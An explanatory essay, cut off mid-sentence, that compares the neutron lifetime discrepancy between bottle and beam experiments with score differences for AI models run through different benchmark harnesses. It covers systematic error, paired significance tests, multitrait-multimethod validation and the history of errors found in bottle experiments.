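# Finding method-specific errors by comparing two measurement methods: neutron lifetimes and AI benchmark scores

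## Two ways to time a neutron and two ways to score a model

Comparing two measurement methods can reveal errors that belong to only one of them. If two methods are meant to measure the same quantity and their results differ by more than chance can explain, then either at least one result is wrong or the methods are measuring different quantities. Physicists have faced such a disagreement for years, because two ways of measuring how long a free neutron lives give answers about ten seconds apart. People who test AI models have a similar problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The same model often gets a different score on the same benchmark when different software runs the test.

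### The lifetime of a free neutron

Neutrons inside stable atomic nuclei last indefinitely. A neutron on its own does not: after about a quarter of an hour, on average, it turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, a particle that hardly ever leaves a trace. Nobody can predict when a particular neutron will decay, but its chance of decaying in the next second never changes, and so a population of neutrons shrinks exponentially. Out of N₀ neutrons at the start, the number left after a time t is

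N(t) = N₀ e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the mean lifetime. After one mean lifetime about 37% of the neutrons remain. Half of them have decayed after 0.69τ, or roughly ten minutes.

The bottle method applies this formula directly. It needs ultracold neutrons, which move so slowly that they bounce off the walls of a suitable container. Experimenters fill the bottle the same way each time, wait, empty it and count the survivors, then repeat with different waits and different rates of collision with the walls, as Wietfeldt (2014) describes in *The Neutron Lifetime*. Comparing the survivors S₁ and S₂ after two waits t₁ and t₂ gives a lifetime of (t₂ − t₁)/ln(S₁/S₂), so the experimenters need not know exactly how many neutrons they started with. The walls sometimes absorb a neutron or give it enough energy to escape. These losses add to decay, so that 1/τ_storage = 1/τ + 1/τ_wall, and in an ordinary material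 bottle they require a correction of about 10%, according to *Probing Dark Energy models with neutrons* (2015). Experimenters usually vary the ratio of wall area to volume and extrapolate to a bottle in which neutrons never touch a wall. The most precise experiment, UCNτ at Los Alamos in New Mexico, avoids wall losses by using magnets to hold the neutrons off the surface of an open bowl, while gravity keeps them from leaving over the top. There Musedinovic, Blokland and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap*, waited between 20 and 1,550 seconds before lowering a detector into the trap. At a lifetime of 878 seconds, about 98% of the neutrons survive the shortest wait and 17% the longest.

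The beam method is the older one. *Comments on Systematic Effects in the NIST Beam Neutron Lifetime Experiment* (Wietfeldt, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 1951, some three decades before anyone stored neutrons in bottles for long. Slow neutrons fly through a stretch of known length, and the experimenters count both the decays there and the neutrons present. The lifetime is the number of neutrons divided by the number of decays per second, which is the same exponential law in the form dN/dt = −N/τ. The most precise beam result comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where a magnetic field and charged electrodes trap the protons from the decays until the team releases them into a detector. Farther along, the beam crosses a thin layer of lithium-6, where a small share of the neutrons react and produce charged fragments, which the team also counts.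 The lifetime is then τ = (R_n ε_p L)/(R_p ε_n v), where R_n and R_p are the count rates for neutrons and protons, ε_n and ε_p the efficiencies of the two counters, L the length of the trap and v a reference speed of 2,200 metres per second. A slower neutron is more likely to decay inside the trap and, in the same proportion, more likely to react in the lithium, so the spread of speeds in the beam largely cancels out. The team still has to know both efficiencies in absolute terms, because they do not cancel.

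Unnoticed losses shift the two results in opposite directions. In a bottle experiment, neutrons that escape are mistaken for neutrons that decayed, so the measured lifetime is too short. Musedinovic and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by skipping the step that removes the more energetic neutrons from the trap before the wait begins, and they measured a significantly shorter lifetime. In a beam experiment, losing protons means that some decays go uncounted, so the measured lifetime is too long. Caylor, Biswas and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap*, their study of proton losses at NIST. Small losses are enough to shift either result by 10 seconds. If the true lifetime were 888 seconds, a leak that by itself would take 21 hours to remove 63% of the neutrons would lower the bottle result to 878. If the true lifetime were 878 seconds,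 losing 1.1% of the protons would raise the beam result to 888.

Physicists get values close to those. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives the averages as 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds for magnetic bottles and 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds for beams, where the figure after the ± is one standard uncertainty, or one sigma. The gap of 10.3 seconds is about five times the combined uncertainty of the two averages. If the stated uncertainties are right, chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a million tries. Physicists found scattering and geometry errors in older bottle experiments, but correcting them opened the gap. A beam experiment in Japan that counts electrons instead of protons measured 877.2 seconds, near the bottle value, but Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024) put its systematic uncertainty alone at about 4 seconds in *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with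 cold neutron beam at J-PARC*. The gap was still unexplained in November 2026, and Silagadze (2026) called it "an open anomaly" in *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays*.

### One task on its way through a harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, so running it on a benchmark requires software that builds its prompts, runs its tools, limits its resources and collects its answers. This software is called the harness, though many sources call it a scaffold. The harness is to the model roughly what the magnets, electrodes and counters at NIST are to the neutrons.

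SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems in which the model has to repair a fault in real software. For each problem, the harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of the fault and a list of available tools. It also fixes the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Evaluators use different prompts and settings even on much simpler tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found four different prompt templates and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1.

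The prompt then goes to the model, often over the internet to a company that hosts it. Most errors at this step are mundane. Hosts sometimes refuse requests that arrive too quickly, or cut off the end of an answer. On one route that Epoch AI tested, the requested level of reasoning effort never reached the host correctly, and three supposedly different settings performed the same.

The model returns more text, which the harness reads as either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes everything that follows to decisions by whoever built the harness: how to handle a malformed request, whether to try again, how to condense the growing record of earlier steps, and when to stop. A repair task repeats this loop many times. If the harness drops an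 error message from the record at one step, the model has to work without it at every later step.

The commands run in an environment, typically an isolated virtual machine or container. If the environment lacks a software package or enough memory, a correct repair can fail. Sometimes a task won't run at all. OpenAI reported results for its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. The environment can also inflate a score if it gives the agent web access, because the agent may find the benchmark's data and copy the solution.

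After the model finishes, the harness runs tests on the repaired code and records a pass or a failure. Other benchmarks use a text-matching rule to extract the model's answer, or a second model to grade it. Benchmarks also need a rule for runs that crash. For its public results, Epoch AI resolves all errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. When it compared hosting companies, it retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining error as a failure. A question that a host keeps refusing therefore counted as a failure in that comparison, but in the public results it would normally have to be resolved before Epoch AI reported a score.

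The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, and it depends on all of these choices. Epoch AI reports that the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 15 percentage points between harnesses.

Some of the choices are deliberate elicitation, which means setting the prompt, tools, budget and number of attempts to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators call its models through its own Responses interface instead of the older standard one. The closest parallel in the neutron experiments is the high voltage in front of the proton detector at NIST. Decay protons carry too little energy to get through the insensitive layer on the detector's surface, so the detector would miss them if the team didn't accelerate them with 25,000 volts or more.

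### What can be wrong with a result

To call a result wrong, we first have to say what quantity it was supposed to equal. This quantity is the measurand, and the person measuring has to state it beforehand. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* discusses its definition as the "quantity intended to be measured." For the neutron, the measurand is the mean time to decay by any route. Counting the neutrons that survive in a bottle accounts for every decay, while counting protons in a beam experiment accounts only for decays that produce a proton. As Silagadze notes, the bottle therefore gives a total lifetime and the beam a partial one, and the two are equal only if practically every neutron decays in the ordinary way. With benchmarks, the measurand is often unstated. One candidate is "how good the model is at repairing software," but this doesn't specify how to measure it. A candidate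 that does is the share of a specified set of 500 problems that the model solves with specified tools, in a specified environment and on a specified budget.

Random error differs from one repetition to the next, so averaging shrinks it. Radioactive decay is random, and UCNτ's data from 2020 alone left a statistical uncertainty of 0.89 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds for all five years of data together. Model scores vary too, because model output involves chance. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%, a difference of about twelve questions on this short test. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range, so the difference may not come from the prompts.

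Averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce a systematic error, because the error shifts every run the same way. If the NIST team has the wrong figure for the share of neutrons that react in the lithium, the mistake affects every run. *Improved Determination of the Neutron Lifetime* (Yue, Dewey and colleagues, 2013) measured that share directly with a second detector instead of calculating it, and the experiment's result moved from 886.3 to 887.7 seconds. Similarly, a benchmark scoring rule that checks only the last line for the answer will miss a correct answer higher up, however many times the benchmark is run.

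A systematic error is method-specific if it affects only one of the two methods, or affects them differently. Losses at the walls are specific to material bottles, because a neutron in a beam has no wall to bounce off. Similarly, a harness that counts refused requests as failures has an error that is absent from one that retries until it gets an answer. Comparing two methods can reveal such errors as a difference between their results.

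Comparing two methods cannot reveal an error they share. In physics, one possible shared error is analysts' bias towards the result they expect. If bottle and beam teams had both drifted towards the same wrong published value, their results would have matched. Musedinovic and colleagues hid the true waiting times from the people analysing the data until independent analyses agreed, so that nobody could steer the result towards a familiar number. A clearer example in benchmarks is a wrong entry in the answer key. Every implementation of GPQA-Diamond uses the same questions and answers, so a model that answered that question correctly would lose the same point in every harness.

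Bottle and beam experiments are open to different systematic errors, which is why physicists would trust a lifetime on which both agreed, according to Physics World's *Mystery of neutron-lifetime discrepancy deepens* (2013). Two harnesses with separately written prompts, tool loops and scoring code are also open to different errors, but unlike a bottle or a beam, a harness helps produce the performance it records. Can comparing two harnesses still check a benchmark score the way comparing two methods checks a neutron lifetime?

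## What a disagreement shows and what an agreement can hide

A measured result has three parts: the true value, a bias, which is the sum of the method's systematic errors, and some noise, or random error. If methods A and B both measure a true value T, their results are

R_A = T + b_A + e_A

R_B = T + b_B + e_B

where b stands for bias and e for noise. Subtracting one from the other gives

R_A − R_B = (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

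The neutron's true lifetime, T, cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other. This is useful because nobody knows T, but the gap alone therefore gives no information about it.

If the gap is too wide for noise to explain, the two methods have different biases. At least one therefore has a systematic error, but the equation doesn't show which. A beam result 10.3 seconds above the bottle result could mean that the bottle is right and the beam reads 10.3 seconds too long, that the beam is right and the bottle reads 10.3 seconds too short, or that both read too long, the bottle by 10 seconds and the beam by 20.3. Physicists can rule out some combinations by studying the apparatus. For example, they know that leaking neutrons can only shorten the lifetime measured in a bottle.

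Benchmark scores have the same problem. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55 ± 3% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different evaluation settings, but it could not find the exact cause, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

A majority vote among three methods does not settle which are biased, because the third method adds its own bias along with its result. *Neutron Lifetime Discrepancies* (Wietfeldt, 2025) splits the bottle experiments into material and magnetic bottles. The material bottles average 880.1 ± 0.48 seconds, 4.0 sigma above the magnetic bottles and 3.9 sigma below the beams. If all three groups measure the same lifetime and their uncertainties are right, at most one group can be free of bias. The gaps between the groups do not determine the size of each bias,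 because adding five seconds to all three biases would leave the gaps unchanged.

Sometimes outside knowledge is enough to identify a faulty method without comparing it with another. GPQA-Diamond offers four answers to each question, so random guessing earns 25%. The open model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs, which is clearly too low as a measure of scientific knowledge. The score was this low because the strict scoring rule gives no points for an answer in the wrong format.

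### The premise that both methods measure the same thing

T cancels only if it is the same T in both equations. If the methods have different measurands, the gap becomes

R_A − R_B = (T_A − T_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

and it can be wide even when neither method has any bias. Suppose that 1.2% of neutrons decayed without producing a proton. A flawless bottle experiment would then measure 877.8 seconds and a flawless beam experiment that counts protons about 888. Wietfeldt considers it hardly plausible that new physics fully explains the discrepancies, and sees systematic errors as the main problem. The two kinds of bottle support this view, because both count surviving neutrons. A decay without a proton would affect them equally and leave the 4.0 sigma between them unexplained.

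Two scores on the same named benchmark can have different measurands. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation runs only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure. A model that solves 339 of them scores 70.0%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 67.8%, if it failed all 16 missing problems, to 71.0%, if it solved them all. Epoch AI also upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade are not strictly comparable. Mismatches like these are easy to correct once evaluators publish their task lists and versions. It is harder to say whether a score has any true value apart from a harness. The argument below assumes that two evaluators agree on at least the tasks, the tools and the budget.

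### How wide a gap has to be

We judge a gap between two results by comparing it with the noise expected in their difference. Independent errors partly cancel, so their uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the beams and the magnetic bottles, the combined uncertainty is √(2.0² + 0.3²) = 2.02 seconds, so the 10.3-second gap is 10.3/2.02 = 5.1 sigma. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the beam, so a bottle average with no uncertainty would barely change the result.

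The 5.1 sigma figure depends on the stated uncertainties, which include each team's own estimate of its systematic errors. Wietfeldt thinks most experimenters estimate their statistical errors correctly but underestimate the systematic ones, "sometimes by a lot." If the uncertainty of the beam average were really 4 seconds, the same gap would be only 2.6 sigma. So if both methods measure the same quantity, the gap is strong evidence that at least one team's list of errors is incomplete, but much weaker evidence for a more exotic explanation.

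For benchmarks the calculation has an extra step, because both harnesses attempt the same tasks. Take a model that runs through two harnesses on 500 tasks, with these results:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 320 | 40 | 360 |
| A fails | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 340 | 160 | 500 |

Harness A scores 72% and harness B 68%, a gap of 4 points. If we treat the scores as coming from two independent samples of tasks, each has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/500), where p is the score, or about 2 points. The standard error of the gap is then 2.9 points, so the gap is 1.4 sigma. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

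The paired calculation uses the difference on each task, which is +1 for 40 tasks, −1 for 20 and 0 for the other 440. These differences have a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.118. The standard error is therefore √(0.118/500), or 1.5 points, and the gap is now 2.6 sigma. Treating the 60 tasks that only one harness solved as coin tosses gives nearly the same answer. If the choice of harness made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to be solved by A or by B. We would expect A to solve 30 of them, give or take 3.9, but it solved 40.

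Pairing helps because mostly the same tasks are easy or hard under both harnesses. The variance of the difference is Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where the covariance, Cov(A, B), grows as A and B succeed and fail together more often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams, where 60% against 50% means more if both students sat the same exam than if one sat last year's, which may have been easier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement "free" and recommends the paired version wherever feasible.

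This calculation requires more than the two scores. If A had solved 140 tasks that B missed, and B had solved 120 that A missed, the scores would still be 72% and 68%, but the gap would be only 1.2 sigma. Evaluators therefore need to publish results task by task.

Some of the 60 tasks might also come out differently if the same harness ran again. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from using these particular tasks and not others like them. Averaging over several runs reduces prediction noise. In one of Wang's examples, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point differed by 1.7 sigma on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, and by 3.5 sigma after averaging over five successive training checkpoints. Data noise matters only for conclusions beyond the 500 tasks, so a test of whether two harnesses differ on exactly these tasks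 needs to account only for prediction noise.

The 2.6 sigma may still be too high, because it treats the tasks as independent. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. If harness B lacked a package that one of these projects needs, that single fault could make it fail 20 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a version of the standard error for questions that come in related groups. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would reduce 2.6 sigma to between 1.0 and 1.6.

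### Errors that both harnesses share

If two results agree within the noise, we can conclude only that b_A and b_B are about equal. Both may be zero, or both methods may be wrong by about the same amount.

Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with its independent runs for eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the eight pairs differed significantly, and the widest gaps were one standard error. This is decent evidence that the developers had not inflated their scores by much, although the comparison would have missed a gap of less than about four points. It is weak evidence that the scores are right. Epoch AI notes that the comparison would not capture biases in its own method, and a wrong answer key would affect both sets of scores.

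Two harnesses usually have much more in common than a bottle and a beam, because they run the same tasks and judge the results with the same answer keys, tests or grading models. The best-documented example of a shared error comes from SWE-bench Verified. A model's repair counts only if it passes all the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own repair, and the model never sees those tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 problems from an older version and keeping 500.

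OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems the tests were too narrow. They demanded details that the description never mentioned, and so rejected correct repairs. In one case the tests import a function called get_annotation. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails immediately.
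- In 26 problems the tests were too wide. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. Models often fixed the fault described and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, but even if the other 362 were flawless, 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. Comparing harnesses would reveal these faults only if one harness led the model to write more correct repairs that the tests reject. If the tests reject 50 correct repairs in each harness, both scores drop by 10 points and the gap between them stays the same.

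OpenAI also found an error that raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each of them could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text word for word for some tasks, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training. A model has this knowledge whichever harness is used. Because faulty tests lower its score and remembered solutions raise it, the total can look plausible even when both errors are large.

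OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The audit behind this estimate compared two methods. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks among 731, and human engineers found 249. But both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Neither group could find a broken task that the filter had missed, however well they agreed on the flagged ones.

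Both audits exposed the errors because engineers read the tests rather than only running them. To find an error that two methods share, an evaluator needs a check that does not depend on the part they have in common.

### Separating the trait from the method

Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because people fill in all questionnaires in the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed what became the classic way to tell these explanations apart. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit," whose scores reflect both the trait and the procedure. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods each, then lists the correlations between all the measures. A correlation of 1 means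 that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. One method was ratings by classmates, and the other was a word-association test. For two of the traits, courtesy and honesty, the matrix looks like this:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
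|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Two methods should agree about the same trait. Here the correlations are only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty.
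2. That agreement should be stronger than the correlation between measures with neither trait nor method in common. It isn't, because courtesy in the word test correlates at 0.14 with honesty as rated by classmates.
3. It should also be stronger than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Those correlations are 0.74 and 0.27, so the data fail badly.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. Checking this takes at least three traits.

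The rest of the matrix suggests that the 0.74 correlation mostly reflects how children rate their classmates. Children who think well of a classmate probably rate that classmate highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who had only the classmates' ratings would instead conclude that courteous children are honest.

We can apply the matrix to AI benchmarks by replacing the children with models, the traits with capabilities and the methods with harnesses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats a capability as something that can't be measured directly and should be inferred from several benchmarks together. Suppose evaluators tested fifty models on software repair and on science questions, each in harnesses A and B. If the repair scores in A correlated more closely with the science scores in A than with the repair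 scores in B, the harness would be affecting the models' ranking more than the capability was.

The matrix can't replace the simple subtraction, because a harness that took 4 points off every model's score would leave all the correlations unchanged. The matrix can detect only a harness effect that differs from model to model, which is called an interaction. It can't be used for neutrons, because they all have the same lifetime and there is no variation to correlate.

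No study of this kind has yet tested each of several capabilities with each of several harnesses. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came close in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They asked whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they are meant to measure the same concept or because they share a score format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model. Both mattered, but sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138 in their regression). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a model and all others, the effect of concept disappeared.

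Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study that ran some of the same tests with different prompts. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, which required a free-form answer to match a label exactly, the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not. A second harness can expose this sort of method-specific error, but the evidence here is weak because only three models appeared in both studies. With three models, a rank correlation without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

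Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the purpose. Campbell and Fiske point out that a habit of agreeing with every statement is a nuisance to one tester and the thing another wants to study. Similarly, a good retry rule is a nuisance to someone comparing models, but a company choosing a coding product would want the score to include the rule's effect.

### Whether agreement confirms a result

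Philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent methods support it. William Wimsatt defended robustness as a way to tell real things from artefacts of a particular method. He also coined the word "pseudorobustness" for cases where the methods only seem independent.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, work out what independence has to mean. Suppose that two observations are each four times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If they are independent given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, together they are 4 × 4 = 16 times as probable if it is true as if it is false. If the second observation merely repeats the errors of the first, the factor stays at 4. Stegenga and Menon show that using different materials or theories is not enough, though many philosophers had assumed it was, and that two such methods can even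 support a hypothesis less strongly together than one of them does alone. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, also examines when and how far robustness confirms a result, and develops two rules for how modellers and experimenters should update their probabilities in light of new results.

Stegenga and Menon's example of pseudorobustness is the mesosome, a structure that biologists reported inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers saw it under both electron and light microscopes, in samples prepared in several ways. They even purified it and spent years trying to find its function. Most scientists now think preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does no harm if it is beyond reasonable doubt, like the wave theory of light that many microscopes rely on. By that standard, two harnesses can safely share a programming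 language, but not a set of tests that rejects correct answers.

Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that different methods usually don't agree, and that scientists most need guidance when they don't. For example, doctors' experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggested that it also travels through the air. The advice to trust what all methods support doesn't help in such a case, and Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" there because using several methods created the disagreement.

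One answer, which Stegenga attributes to Allan Franklin, is to gather evidence with more techniques until the results converge. Stegenga objects that more techniques can also produce more disagreement, as the three neutron averages illustrate. In *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, Hey (2015) draws on clinical research to reply to Stegenga that robustness still matters as an aim of inquiry. Scientists who want their methods to agree have a reason to investigate any discrepancy between them.

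This reply fits the neutron case well. Stegenga is right that we cannot tell from two conflicting averages which lifetime to believe. But a gap of 5.1 sigma means that at least one team has almost certainly not accounted for all its errors, unless beam and bottle measure different things. Agreement would not have ruled out such errors, since beam and bottle results once agreed while some of the bottle results were biased.

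## How scattering and geometry errors were found in bottle experiments

In 2003 physicists had little reason to doubt the bottle experiments. The most precise one had measured a neutron lifetime of 885.4 seconds, close to the newest beam result of 886.3 seconds and the world average of 885.7 ± 0.8 seconds. Over the next nine years, physicists lowered two of the leading bottle results by four to six seconds each. They began looking for errors because two bottle experiments disagreed, and most of the errors they found involved how such experiments correct for the effects of the bottle's walls.

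### Extrapolating to a bottle without walls

The wall losses that add to decay in a material bottle depend on how often neutrons hit a wall. If the neutrons have density ρ and speed v, walls of area S take ρvS/4 hits per second. A vessel of volume V contains ρV neutrons, so each of them hits a wall vS/4V times per second and flies an average distance of 4V/S between hits. This distance is the mean free path, λ. If a neutron has a chance μ of disappearing at each hit, then

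1/τ_storage = 1/τ_n + μv/λ, with λ = 4V/S

where τ_storage is the storage time measured in the vessel and τ_n is the lifetime of a free neutron.

Physicists can't calculate μ well enough to subtract the losses directly. *Temperature dependence of the probability of "small heating" and total losses* (Cherniavsky, Lychagin and colleagues, 2019) reports that for the oil that coats the walls in many of these experiments, the losses were three times what physicists had expected from the oil's bulk properties. Instead of calculating the losses, experimenters measure the storage time in two vessels of different sizes with the same coating. Neutrons hit the walls of the smaller vessel more often, so its storage time is shorter. Experimenters plot 1/τ_storage against 1/λ for both vessels and extend a straight line through the two points to where 1/λ is zero. There the wall losses vanish, and the line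 gives 1/τ_n. This extrapolation requires only the ratio of the two loss rates, which follows from the dimensions of the vessels if the walls are identical.

For example, suppose the true lifetime is 880 seconds, so neutrons decay at a rate of 11.364 × 10⁻⁴ per second. The walls of a large vessel remove another 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per second, and the walls of a smaller vessel, which neutrons hit twice as often, remove 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The experimenters measure storage times of 808.8 and 748.3 seconds, or total loss rates of 12.364 × 10⁻⁴ and 13.364 × 10⁻⁴ per second. Doubling the first rate and subtracting the second cancels the wall losses and leaves (2 × 12.364 − 13.364) × 10⁻⁴ = 11.364 × 10⁻⁴ per second, which corresponds to a lifetime of 880 seconds.

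Suppose the coating in the small vessel is slightly worse, which raises its wall losses by 3% to 2.06 × 10⁻⁴ per second. Its storage time drops by just over three seconds, to 745.0. Experimenters who still assume the ratio is exactly 2 will calculate 2 × 12.364 − 13.424 = 11.304, which is a lifetime of 884.7 seconds. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the error, and neither would the graph, because a straight line always fits two points.

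Leaks alone can only make the measured lifetime too short, but in this example it is too long because the experimenters overestimated the losses and subtracted too much. Wall area is a nuisance setting, like the memory limit in a benchmark's test environment, and extrapolating to zero wall area works only if nothing else changes with it.

### The first clash was between two bottles

Arzumanov, Bondarenko and colleagues measured a lifetime of 885.4 seconds in 2000, using a bottle made of two cylinders, one inside the other. *Neutron Lifetime Value Measured by Storing Ultra-Cold Neutrons* reports a statistical uncertainty of 0.9 seconds and a systematic uncertainty of 0.4 seconds. An older bottle experiment, MAMBO I, had measured 887.6 ± 3 seconds in 1989. Beam experiments gave values similar to the 2000 result but much less precise: 889.2 seconds in 1996, with a combined uncertainty of nearly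 5 seconds, and 886.3 ± 3.4 seconds at NIST in 2003. Beam and bottle results therefore agreed, but the beam measurements were too imprecise to expose an error of five seconds in a bottle experiment.

In 2005 a team led by A. P. Serebrov of the Petersburg Nuclear Physics Institute published a result of 878.5 ± 0.8 seconds from a bottle called Gravitrap. In *Neutron lifetime measurements using gravitationally trapped ultracold neutrons*, Serebrov, Varlamov and colleagues describe a vessel that has an opening in its side and can turn like a drum. The team filled it with the opening at the bottom, then turned it, pausing for 300 seconds with the vessel tilted so that the fastest neutrons could spill out. They then turned the opening to the top, where most of the neutrons were too slow to climb out. After a wait of 300 or 2,000 seconds, they turned the vessel back in five steps and counted the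 neutrons that poured out, the faster ones first. They did this with two vessels, and neutrons hit the walls 2.5 times as often in one as in the other.

Gravitrap's main advantage was its coating, an oil frozen at about −160 °C, which lost only about two neutrons per million collisions. Wall losses were only 1% of the decay rate, and the longest storage time was about 5 seconds shorter than the neutron lifetime. *Measurement of the neutron lifetime using a gravitational trap* gives storage times of about 780 and 500 seconds for the two-cylinder experiment, which therefore had to extrapolate over more than 100 seconds. In Gravitrap, the 3% mismatch in the example above would shift the measured lifetime by less than half a second.

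The new result was 6.5 sigma below the world average and 6.9 seconds, or 5.5 sigma, below the two-cylinder result. It differed from the NIST beam result by more, 7.8 seconds, but the beam result was so imprecise that this was only 2.2 sigma. Physicists were therefore alarmed by the disagreement between the two bottle experiments. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the world average, left the new value out but warned that the average was suspect until someone understood the disagreement.

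Serebrov and his colleagues had already measured a long lifetime, 888.4 seconds, in 1992 with an earlier version of the same apparatus, coated with solid oxygen instead of oil. The later team suspected that the oxygen had covered the narrower vessel slightly less well than the other one, which is the error in the example above.

In *The Puzzle of Neutron Lifetime* (2009), Paul, an outside reviewer, thought that both sides were too confident. Paul noted that the two-cylinder team had checked its wall losses by changing the temperature, but with too few data to detect errors smaller than 2 or 3 seconds, so a systematic uncertainty of 0.4 seconds seemed too small. Paul also called Gravitrap's uncertainties "over optimistic," because the team had combined the data from both vessels and so could not test independently whether size or shape affected the result.

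### MAMBO I and the false plateau

Serebrov's team simulated its own experiment and found no error close to 7 seconds. Serebrov and his colleague A. K. Fomin then examined the experiments that disagreed with it. They give their fullest account in *A New World Average Value for the Neutron Lifetime* (2010).

MAMBO I was a glass box at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, 30 centimetres high and 40 wide, with a rear wall that the team could place up to 55 centimetres from the front. In a plain box of this size, moving the wall from 55 to 10 centimetres shortens the mean free path from 26 to 13 centimetres. The team coated the glass with Fomblin, a hydrogen-free fluorinated oil that was liquid at the temperatures they used.

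Extrapolation is harder with real neutrons because they have a range of speeds. Faster neutrons hit the walls more often and are more likely to disappear at each hit. The remaining neutrons therefore get slower on average during the wait, and this happens sooner in a small box. The team scaled the waits with the mean free path so that neutrons hit the walls the same number of times per wait in boxes of every size. If the waits were 1,800 and 3,600 seconds in the full-size box, they were 900 and 1,800 seconds in a box with half the mean free path.

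Gravity introduces an error into this scheme because neutrons hit the floor faster than they hit the ceiling, and a longer box has relatively more floor. The team calculated a correction for gravity and a smaller one for differences in the neutrons' initial speeds. Together, the two corrections raised the measured lifetime from about 879 to 887.6 seconds.

Serebrov and Fomin argued that this was too much because the team had neglected two effects:

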